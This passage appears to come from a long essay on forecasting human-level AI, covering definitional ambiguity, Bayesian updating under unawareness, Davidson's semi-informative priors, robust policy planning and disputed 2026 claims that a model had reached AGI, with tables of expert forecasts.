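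The last forecast is close to Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI. It would apply easily to a robot that took a six-month bookkeeping course, but less clearly to a language model, which learns something about nearly every occupation in a single period of training before anyone assigns it a job. Someone has to decide whether to count that training once, against every occupation, or as part of building the machine. There was little reason to ask this in 2016, since most AI systems were built for one task.

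A limit on the cost of a machine's work causes a similar problem. The limit seems simple if each machine replaces one worker and has a price, but the developer of a general model may spend billions of dollars on training and then very little on each task. If training costs $10 billion and the model does a billion hours of work, training adds $10 to the cost of each hour. If the model does only ten million hours, training adds $1,000. The same machine could therefore cost more or less than a lawyer depending on how many customers it has, even though its capabilities are the same.

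Popper's argument doesn't show that definitions must contain assumptions about the machine's design, and forecasters can remove the ones they notice, for example by specifying that training costs don't count. But they can't check their wording against the actual design before someone discovers it. Though more modest than Popper's conclusion, this is enough to explain why a clear description of a capability can become unclear when a machine arrives.

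### The record of AI forecasts

If new knowledge made prediction impossible, forecasts of AI should have a poor record. Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

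Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. AI Impacts later published a page titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, so the comparison between the groups needs particular caution.

Even if the percentages are taken at face value, the samples are too small to show that the groups were alike. The standard error of the difference between 34% and 39% is about 10 percentage points, so a study of this size would miss a true difference of 20 points about half the time. Two groups can also give the same number of years for different reasons, and that number could be right. The predictions do provide evidence against one popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected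 life.

The predictions were not all about the same event either. Armstrong reduced each one to a single date, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He used the date unadjusted if the predictor gave one only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI. Some of the disagreement in the database therefore comes from different definitions, but the dates alone don't show how much.

The predictions are also not independent of one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a similar collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He also noticed that the median forecast had moved later by about a year every year, and had always been between 10 and 50 years away. People may choose a date in that range when they have no idea, because anything sooner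 seems rash and anything later seems overconfident.

The pattern of moving the date back hasn't continued in the surveys by Grace and colleagues, where the predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. If respondents had only been moving the date back as time passed, the wait would have stayed at 45 years. Twenty-four years is still within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular.

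The fifteen failures are weaker evidence about predictability than they seem. Until human-level AI arrives, a prediction of its date can only fail or remain open, so a record that ends in 2012 couldn't contain any successes. All fifteen also failed for the same reason, that human-level AI didn't yet exist, so they are not fifteen separate tests of whether people can predict inventions. They do show that some early researchers were much too optimistic. But Muehlhauser read many of the original statements from 1956 to 1973, when optimism was at its peak, and found that later accounts commonly exaggerate it.

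A forecast that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) won't arrive before a certain date can be proved right before HLMI exists. In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently predicted there would be no HLMI within ten years, partly because of the abilities AI systems still lacked. By his own definition he was right, since machines still can't do many of the physical jobs on the list of occupations. His success is only weak evidence of skill, because most AI researchers surveyed that year would have made the same prediction.

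Almost all of the computer scientists in Michie's early-1970s poll expected human-level computing to take more than 20 years, and they were right. Their estimates were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. About 50 years later, in 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", roughly the level of an unskilled person. The 50-year forecast was very good by that standard, but too early if "human-level" meant doing every job that people do.

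## Probabilities when the possibilities cannot all be listed

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments leave room for forecasts of what machines will do, as opposed to how they will work. But many forecasters estimate the probability of HLMI by listing the ways it could come about and adding up their chances. The list can leave out a possibility nobody has thought of, such as a new kind of machine or a case that the definition doesn't cover.

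### What a bookkeeper doesn't know

A bookkeeper can be unsure in several ways about whether their job will last. One is risk, where the bookkeeper knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, if records show that 8% of bookkeeping firms close each year, and nothing sets this bookkeeper's firm apart, the firm has an 8% chance of closing within a year.

The owner will either buy a particular accounting program next month or not, but no records show how often owners like this one buy it. This is a case of Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk in 1921.

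Whether AI will do most bookkeeping by 2040 is a case of deep uncertainty, which means that people don't know, or can't agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. One expert extrapolates from test scores, while another looks at how slowly factories adopted electricity.

Unawareness differs from uncertainty. A bookkeeper in 1960 probably had not assigned any probability to the electronic spreadsheet, because the idea had never come up. Experts can be deeply uncertain about possibilities they have discussed for years, while someone unaware of a possibility may feel quite sure of their forecast.

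### Why the list has to be complete

In the standard model, a forecaster lists possibilities of which exactly one will come true and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. After learning that A is true, the forecaster's new probability for B is P(A and B) / P(A). The update removes the possibilities that A rules out and scales up the rest in proportion.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the first HLMI will be a single large model (60%), a brain emulation (20%) or a product of simulated evolution (20%). If simulated evolution turns out to be impossible, the other two rise to 75% and 25%. But no evidence can move any probability to a kind of machine that isn't on the list. Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the standard rule for updating probabilities applies only while the list stays the same, and becoming aware of a new possibility changes the list.

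A forecaster can add a catch-all entry for "something not on the list" and could base its probability on experience, as the economists Grant and Quiggin suggest. For example, a forecaster who left the actual outcome off 3 of 20 similar lists might start with 15%.

A catch-all for unlisted possibilities keeps the listed ones from taking up the whole 100%, but its probability is hard to update. Suppose the catch-all has 15%, and an AI system then gets a surprising test result that had a 50% chance if the first high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be of a listed kind. The forecaster also needs the chance of this result if the first HLMI will be of an unlisted kind, and nobody can say what that is. The catch-all would fall to about 3% if that chance were 10%, and rise to about 24% if it were 90%.

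Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all like "everything else" is well defined for someone who can't describe the full set of possibilities. They admit that people have beliefs about things they can't describe precisely, and conclude that a person may use a catch-all but that rationality doesn't obviously require one. Someone publishing a forecast has more reason to include one, since omitting it implies that the list is complete.

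### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose the forecaster, who has no catch-all, reads Drexler and realizes that the first HLMI could be a collection of specialized services. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such discoveries. The ratio between the probabilities of any two old possibilities should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. If the forecaster assigns 25% to the collection of services, the probabilities of the old possibilities each fall by a quarter, to 45%, 15% and 15%. A single large model is still three times as likely as a brain emulation. The forecaster chooses the 25% by judgment, because the rule fixes only the ratios between the old possibilities.

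The rule can't apply to a possibility and its denial. The ratio of "a single large model" to "anything else" was 60 to 40 and is now 45 to 55. If that ratio also had to stay at 60 to 40, the new possibility would have a probability of zero.

The rule is appealing because merely hearing of a new possibility seems to be no reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson object that it sometimes is. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You hadn't considered this, and it reasonably lowers the probability of an affair relative to that of their being just good friends.

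In another of their examples, someone going to the cinema expects a thriller or a comedy in French or German, then realizes that films also differ in how difficult their language is. The cinema's owner is simple-minded and so probably chose a film with easy language, which the person associates with thrillers. This makes a thriller more likely relative to a comedy than before, although the person has added no new outcome and has only divided the old possibilities more finely.

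The same can happen with HLMI. A forecaster may realize for the first time that AI could do AI research, and that this would speed up work on large models much more than work on brain scanning. The forecaster should then raise the ratio between those two possibilities above three to one.

Defenders can say that in such cases the person first becomes aware of the possibility, which leaves the ratios alone, and then learns something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since the person receives no new information between the two. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but different ones, arguing that philosophers first need a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes, and then a rule for extending beliefs to the new set. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have loosened the original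 rule so that a discovery can reduce the probability of an old possibility to zero. This handles discoveries that refute an old idea, but not the surprise party case, where the discovery only makes the affair less likely.

Steele and Stefánsson seem right that the ratios should stay the same when the discovery has no bearing on how the old possibilities compare, and may change otherwise. Discovering a new route to HLMI will often bear on how the old routes compare, because most routes compete for the same chips, researchers and money.

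A discovery can also split the forecast event into cases the forecaster hadn't distinguished. For example, a forecaster might write "a machine does every job" and then learn that thousands of agents might do the jobs together. The forecaster then has to decide whether the group counts as a machine, and keeping the old ratios between probabilities doesn't help with that decision.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

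The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that people's lists of possibilities are often incomplete. According to Stanford, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported as well as the ones they accepted. If this has happened at every stage so far, it is probably happening now. Stanford calls this argument a "new induction over the history of science" (quoted in Brigandt 2007, *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp*).

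The argument targets eliminative inference, accepting one hypothesis because all its competitors have failed. This works only if the list of competitors includes every serious one. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, cites a question Stanford takes from the physicist Pierre Duhem: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" A skeptic reasons this way when arguing that HLMI won't arrive this century because language models will stall and brain scanning is too slow. An optimist does the same when arguing that HLMI must be near because researchers are close to overcoming every known obstacle.

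Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses the objection that the scientific community as a whole may think of ideas that individual scientists miss. Ruhmkorff finds two replies to it inadequate, and argues that Stanford gives no evidence that today's accepted theories have plausible rivals nobody has thought of. The objection has some force for AI too, since many thousands of researchers are looking for routes to HLMI. It counts against expecting a missing idea in every case, but a forecaster needs only some chance of one, and the history Stanford describes is a good reason not to set that chance at zero.

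Stanford's argument doesn't determine how much probability the catch-all should get, or even whether unawareness should make the forecast date earlier or later. A route to HLMI that nobody has thought of can only raise the chance that it arrives by 2040, and an obstacle that nobody has thought of can only lower that chance.

### One forecast, three numbers

Suppose a forecaster tries to allow for both unlisted routes and unforeseen problems with the definition, and gives these probabilities for the end of 2040.

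| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| HLMI has arrived by a listed route | 40% |
| HLMI has arrived by an unlisted route | 15% |
| The definition no longer gives an answer | 10% |
| HLMI has not arrived | 35% |

The chance of HLMI by 2040 is 55% if only clear cases count. There is also a 10% chance that the definition fails. If the forecaster excludes those futures, the chance of HLMI is 55/90, or 61%. If people could settle those futures either way, the forecast is a range from 55% to 65%, and its width equals the chance that the definition fails.

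The 55% applies to a bet that pays only if a machine clearly meets the definition, and the 61% applies to a bet that is cancelled if the definition doesn't settle the case. A forecaster who knows who will judge the question can give a single probability instead of a range. If the judge would accept a doubtful machine 30% of the time, the chance of a "yes" is 55% + 0.3 × 10%, or 58%.

A government would be unwise to rely on the 61% because it leaves out the futures in which the definition fails, and some of those may contain very powerful machines.

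The 10% covers readings of "AGI" that the forecaster can't describe, unlike the known readings, which have their own weights. People won't distinguish these other readings until an unexpected machine or a change in human work forces them to.

The definition is also more likely to fail for unlisted kinds of machine, since its author wasn't thinking of them. Suppose they account for 8 of the 10 percentage points, and listed kinds for the other 2. The definition then fails in 8 out of 23, or 35%, of the futures with an unlisted kind of machine, but in only 2 out of 42, or about 5%, of those with a listed kind.

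### A date without a list of routes

These difficulties arise because the forecaster starts from a list of routes. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without listing every way a fire can start. Similarly, a forecaster can put a probability distribution directly on the date of HLMI.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) does this for AGI, defined as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field and that it hasn't yet produced AGI.

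The simplest version treats each year as a trial that may succeed. Let 1/N be the chance of success in the first year. After n failures, the chance in the next year falls to 1/(N + n). This assumes Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next t years cancels almost everything, and the chance of at least one success is

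P = t / (N + n − 1 + t)

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating chances from a record of successes and failures, corresponds to N = 2. With 64 yearly failures by 2020, it gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

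Davidson therefore chose N by looking at reference classes, groups of past or present cases that resemble the development of AGI.

| Reference class | Suggested chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | About 1 in 300, but anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
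| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant and the conjectures the least relevant, although the conjectures have the best data. The central choice of 1 in 300 gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036. The calculation uses the same formula that gave a date for the Riemann hypothesis from its age, except that it adds 299 years to the age of the problem.

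Counting researchers' years of work instead of calendar years raises the central estimate to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raises it to 15%, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly. Combining the approaches, with an initial 10% probability that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimated the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other plausible choices gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

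Leaving out the possible routes to AGI also leaves out most of the evidence about progress. If AGI still doesn't exist at the end of 2026, the version based on calendar years gives only a 10/379 (2.6%) chance that it will arrive in the following ten years. It would give the same figure if AI had not improved at all since 2020. Davidson meant the result to be a starting point that people adjust using other evidence, but to do so they have to judge how close current systems are to AGI, which again requires some idea of the possible routes.

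The approach doesn't remove the need for a definition either. Davidson lists as a weakness that the estimates are insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. Replacing "any human" with "a typical human" would make the target easier to reach, but the same reference classes would still seem relevant. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong explanation of the model, suggests that an outcome might have some degree of "AGI-ness" rather than simply being AGI or not, and objects that there was no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson answers part of this well by fixing the chance of success over a period such as the first twenty years, so that dividing the period into months instead of years makes almost no difference, but this doesn't help if AGI arrives by degrees.

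Davidson's numbers are still useful because readers can see and change the judgments behind them. Someone who refuses to give a probability also makes a judgment, but doesn't show it. Suppose a $10 million program would prevent $1 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2036, and would otherwise be wasted. The program is worth funding if the chance of AGI by then is above 1%, which is about what Davidson's skeptical settings give. An official who rejects it because "nobody can know" is acting as if the chance were lower than 1%. The official might have other reasons for refusing, but could then state them.

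### Choosing a plan without agreeing on a date

Planners facing deep uncertainty often look for a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely one. Suppose a government is preparing for job losses from HLMI. The table gives the total cost of each plan in billions of dollars, including the damage from being unprepared.

| Plan | HLMI arrives by 2035 | HLMI arrives after 2060 |
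|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 40 | 40 |
| Build a benefits system that can expand quickly | 50 | 15 |
| Wait | 120 | 5 |

The expandable system costs at most $10 billion more than the best plan in either future, though it is never the best plan itself. Full preparation can cost $35 billion more than the best plan, and waiting can cost $80 billion more. If these are the only two futures, the expandable system also has the lowest average cost for anyone who puts the chance of early arrival between 12.5% and 71%. Officials who put it at 20% and 60% can therefore agree on the plan.

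Sarma and colleagues give similar advice in their 2026 report for RAND. They recommend using AGI forecasts to build scenarios, as defense planners do when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They favor investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. Examples are technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination.

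They also match the timing of each policy to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, even before anyone sells them. Help for workers can respond to actual effects on jobs, provided governments build the programs in advance. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast.

This approach has limits, some of which Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. Preparation uses money that could solve present problems, and badly designed rules can hold back useful research. If AGI arrives within a few years, many of the institutions they recommend won't be ready. Planners can also only compare the futures they list, so a plan that does well in all of them may do badly in one they never imagined. General abilities, such as testing a new kind of system quickly, probably help more with such surprises than a detailed plan for one kind of machine.

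### Where the definition goes

A scenario can describe an outcome without using the term HLMI. "Half of all bookkeepers lose their jobs within two years" describes what a labor ministry needs to prepare for, whether the cause is one machine, a thousand agents or a program that fits no current definition. In the 2040 example, the ministry could plan for job losses without deciding how to count the 10%.

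But planners still need definitions of smaller events to recognize which scenario is happening. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering assumptions about long timelines if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. "Multiweek" presumably refers to the time a person would need, since a large group of agents might finish in an afternoon. The 50% is harder to interpret. If writing code takes up 60% of researchers' hours and AI does 90% of the coding, then AI has automated 54% of the work measured in hours, even if people still make every decision about what to study.

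Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They observe that AI systems have already passed professional exams without any dramatic change in policy, and that people dispute a threshold's importance when a system crosses it. Their own triggers only call for a reassessment, so an ambiguous one may lead to little worse than an unnecessary meeting. A law that automatically raised unemployment benefits once AI had displaced a million workers would need a much more exact definition, including how to tell whether a worker had lost a job to AI or to a recession.

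## Whether high-level machine intelligence arrives on one date

HLMI may not arrive on a single date, although a forecast such as "HLMI by 2040" assumes that it will. Machines could reach human level at different tasks decades apart, companies could take years to put a new system to use, and the first system to meet a definition could be known only to its developer.

### Uneven abilities

A forecaster's choice of definition matters much more because AI is "jagged", meaning that it is excellent at some things and poor at others that people find no harder. The policy researcher Helen Toner therefore expects long gaps between the dates on which AI meets different definitions of AGI. If it instead progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, she points out, it might meet most of them at roughly the same time.

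Suppose human work requires ten equally important abilities, and machines reach human level at the first in January 2030. If the others follow one every three months, machines have five abilities by January 2031 and all ten by April 2032. If they follow one every two years, machines have five in 2038 and all ten in 2048. In the slower case, two forecasters who expect the same progress would give dates ten years apart if one's definition requires half the abilities and the other's requires all of them. By 2048, machines would also have had 18 years to improve at the first ability, so a system that only just matched people at the last would probably be far better than them at the first.

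The chance of having every ability by a given year depends on how closely the abilities are linked. If each of ten abilities has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040, the chance of having all ten by then is about 35% (0.9¹⁰) if they are independent, but 90% if a single advance would bring them all.

Some researchers expect such an advance. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project argues that once AI has fully automated AI research, its remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn the same thing, will disappear relatively quickly. If Kokotajlo is right, machines could meet the loose and strict definitions within months of each other, and HLMI would arrive on something close to one date. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes a less clear-cut possibility in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*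 (张), a Chinese-language article about a discussion among three AI researchers. AI might do brilliantly on every benchmark and still struggle to move from simulations to the real world.

People can also agree about what AI does and disagree about whether general intelligence has already arrived. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google counts the first large language models as general, although they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies adopted it, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from far less reading. AGI therefore arrived several years ago by Agüera y Arcas's standard but is still to come by Bach's.

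### From invention to effects

Even a machine with every ability wouldn't change the economy on the day its developers finished it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the existence of such a machine, its deployment and its effects on society. They warn against assuming that AI will go through these stages as slowly as factory electrification did. Cloud services can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help people deploy it.

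The ChatGPT figure shows that a system can be deployed soon after it exists. It is weaker evidence of how soon economic effects follow deployment, which took a long time with electricity. That delay began when factories first adopted electric power, so it had little to do with how long they waited to get it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, expect the later step to take decades for AI too, because companies have to develop useful products, train workers and reorganize, and governments have to adapt laws. One reason Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra disagree about speed appears in their Asterisk exchange, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organizations doing real work. Cotra asks whether it could instead learn from tasks where data is easy to collect and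 apply the lessons elsewhere. If it can, one new model might become useful in many industries at once. Otherwise, the dates for hospitals, law firms and travel agencies may be years apart.

Sarma and colleagues mention another kind of threshold, based on what goes into a system, such as the amount of computing used to train it. A regulator may find this easier to check than general intelligence. But two systems trained with the same amount of computing can have different abilities, and a company could deliberately stay just below the threshold.

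### A date that outsiders can't see

The first of these stages probably happens inside a company. Suppose a laboratory finishes a machine that meets the definition in October 2029 and announces it in March 2030. A forecast that the machine would exist by the end of 2029 would be right, but a forecast that it would be announced by then would be wrong. Metaculus avoids this problem by asking when a general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". As a result, its median date partly reflects how open forecasters expect companies to be.

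The delay can be long enough to matter. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, in September 2026, came from an unreleased model. Later that year, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even in their model's most aggressive forecast less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

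It is striking that Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI for a living, were so far off about what was happening inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, replies that they had less excuse than this suggests, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace and people should have believed the companies months earlier. Both points can be true, because a company's own account is evidence, but outsiders have reason to discount it when the company benefits from seeming ahead.

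Even someone with access to the laboratory might not be able to determine the date. Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can definitively establish the broad, real-world capabilities that worry people most. The developers might learn only later which of their models was the first to qualify.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. It also reports the higher of Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying at a press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman thought Astra's control of a user's computer was particularly important. He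 predicted that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

That prediction is about a future judgment, much like Turing's prediction about how people would use the word "thinking". It could come true because Astra was a turning point, or because people needed a date and remembered the announcement.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Finding such things would refute a claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, but not a claim that it can do most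 valuable work, since much of that work doesn't depend on them.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions. What counts as "economically valuable work", the charter's phrase, depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. This is a good reason to reject Brockman's and Huang's claims as unsupported, but without a stable definition nobody can show that they are false either.

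ARC Prize, the organization behind the most impressive test result, called Astra meaningful progress toward generalization but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

On September 10, AGI Society published a comparison of Astra against earlier proposed tests. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. It found stronger evidence about mathematics and computer work, although the results varied a lot. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves typing commands to a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so these scores can't be compared directly, but all three are low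 enough that a critic could find plenty of work Astra does badly.

Forrester's later report, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, says Astra has reached "competent" AGI, the lowest of the consultancy's four stages. In another later piece, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. The table compares Astra with these and other standards.

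| Standard | Did Astra meet it in 2026? |
|---|---|
| An open-ended range of language tasks | Yes, as much earlier models did |
| Forrester's "competent" AGI | Yes, according to Forrester |
| 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | Only with the harness that preserved its reasoning |
| All white-collar work | No, according to Patel |
| 95% of occupations, or every task | No, since these include physical work |
| Bach's efficient learning | No, according to Bach |
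| Turing's game | Evidence only from earlier GPT models |
| The ten cognitive domains of Hendrycks and colleagues | No published total |
| Eight of the ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet | Undecided, with the deadline at the end of 2027 |
| "Most economically valuable work" | Nobody has measured it |

Forrester's standard for "competent AGI" is much lower than the name suggests. Such a system acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", carries out related tasks over days, and notices gaps in its knowledge but doesn't reliably fill them. Many people who deny that AGI has arrived would accept that Astra can do this.

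Musser's article also reports that Ben Goertzel, another early promoter of the term AGI, tried Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did only what Goertzel could do alone, but faster. Astra fails under a definition that compares AI with the best human creativity, but an employer who wants ordinary skilled work done quickly might consider it a success.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

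In a 2025 essay, written after OpenAI's model o3 had started a similar argument, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AGI is not a milestone under any definition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which made sense as the goal of the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had exploded, and its use immediately affected the war and world politics. For AGI, they see no level of capability with special significance, and they expect the effects to take decades.

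They trace the proliferation of definitions to a deeper problem. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects, but a definition has to describe the AI system, and the link between the two is weak. They find a serious flaw in each of the three usual approaches:

- A definition based on effects, such as OpenAI's charter, describes the world as well as the machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which a laboratory test can't show.
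- A definition based on how the machine works inside is hard to apply, because researchers can't easily observe or describe those workings. Machines have also passed behavioral tests, such as Turing's, without having the inner qualities that people hoped the tests would detect.
- A definition based on benchmarks encourages developers to build systems that do well on the benchmarks without necessarily being useful.

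They conclude that people could meaningfully identify a system as AGI only after seeing what it led to. A company's declaration of AGI should therefore not change what businesses or governments do.

Events in September 2026 support their view on whether people can recognize AGI when it arrives. Experts who had seen the same scores still disagreed about Astra, and they would be very unlikely to disagree that way about a bomb. There is weaker evidence for their view that a declaration of AGI matters little. When Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in November, the biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, rather than anyone's claim to have built AGI. But a declaration can matter when people have agreed in advance that it will. Until Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract, a declaration could have cost Microsoft billions.

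METR's estimate also bears on the weakest part of the essay's case, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that AI can greatly accelerate its own development. They argue that AI research has other bottlenecks, such as computing, cost and the need for real-world data. But they admit that they could be wrong, that some effects could then be sudden, and that an early-warning system is worth having. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, since AGI and self-improvement could each come without the other. That is a fair criticism of AGI as a target, but some other threshold could still be a milestone.

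A defender of the idea can also reply that "AI does every task at expert level" remains a coherent target however unevenly AI progresses. A child who grows gradually still becomes taller than a parent at some point, though nothing special happens that day. If Tᵢ is the date on which machines first do task i at expert level, then machines as a group have done every task on the date

T = max(T₁, …, Tₙ)

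High-level machine intelligence has a single arrival date if machines eventually do every task on a fixed list. The date may be later if the definition requires one system to do them all, because a new model can get worse at some tasks as it gets better at others. The first system to do the last task may therefore fail at a task that an earlier system could do.

The reply refutes the claim that AGI has to be indefinite, but Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it and still say that nothing important happens on that date. The last task on the list might be minor, and they expect the transformative effects long before AI matches people at everything. A government that waited until T to respond would be very late. Reaching T would still end arguments like Walsh's, because a skeptic could no longer point to a task on the list that AI can't do.

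Mowshowitz makes a similar reply about recursive self-improvement, which means AI building better AI. He thinks it useful to speak of a point by which it has clearly begun, even though it doesn't begin at a single moment. How much the lack of an exact start date matters depends on the forecast's deadline. If people could reasonably date the beginning anywhere from March to September 2028, a forecast that it will begin by 2030 is clearly correct, but a forecast that it will begin by June 2028 could be judged either way.

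### Forecasts of narrower events

Toner advises people to stop using "AGI" and name the specific change they think will matter. AI that fully automates AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one in less time. AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses. AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips could keep operating without them. These changes could happen at quite different times, and someone worried about one of them doesn't need to settle whether the others also count as AGI.

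Forecasters had largely begun to do this by late 2026. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of two kinds of AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gives odds for an event defined by power. The Chinese article reports forecasts by two researchers and by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines.

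| Event | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | Schulman and two others | Credible within two years |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 |
| SAR | Mowshowitz | Below 50% in 2027, but not far below |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI outdoes top experts at all mental work done on a computer | Schulman | Perhaps only three to four years away |
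| An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | About 20% before 2029 |
| The same | Kokotajlo | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Christiano | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Superintelligence | Patel | Expected by 2030 |
| Full automation | Erdil | Median of 2040 |

A single date for AGI would hide much of the information in Erdil's two forecasts. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation almost immediately, Erdil would give full automation about a 20% chance of arriving in the two years to the end of 2028 and another 30% in the twelve years to the end of 2040, or about 10% a year at first and 2.5% a year afterward. Someone who heard only "2040" would reasonably conclude that Erdil saw little chance of dramatic change in the 2020s. Yet Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed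 that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that either one justified a serious plan.

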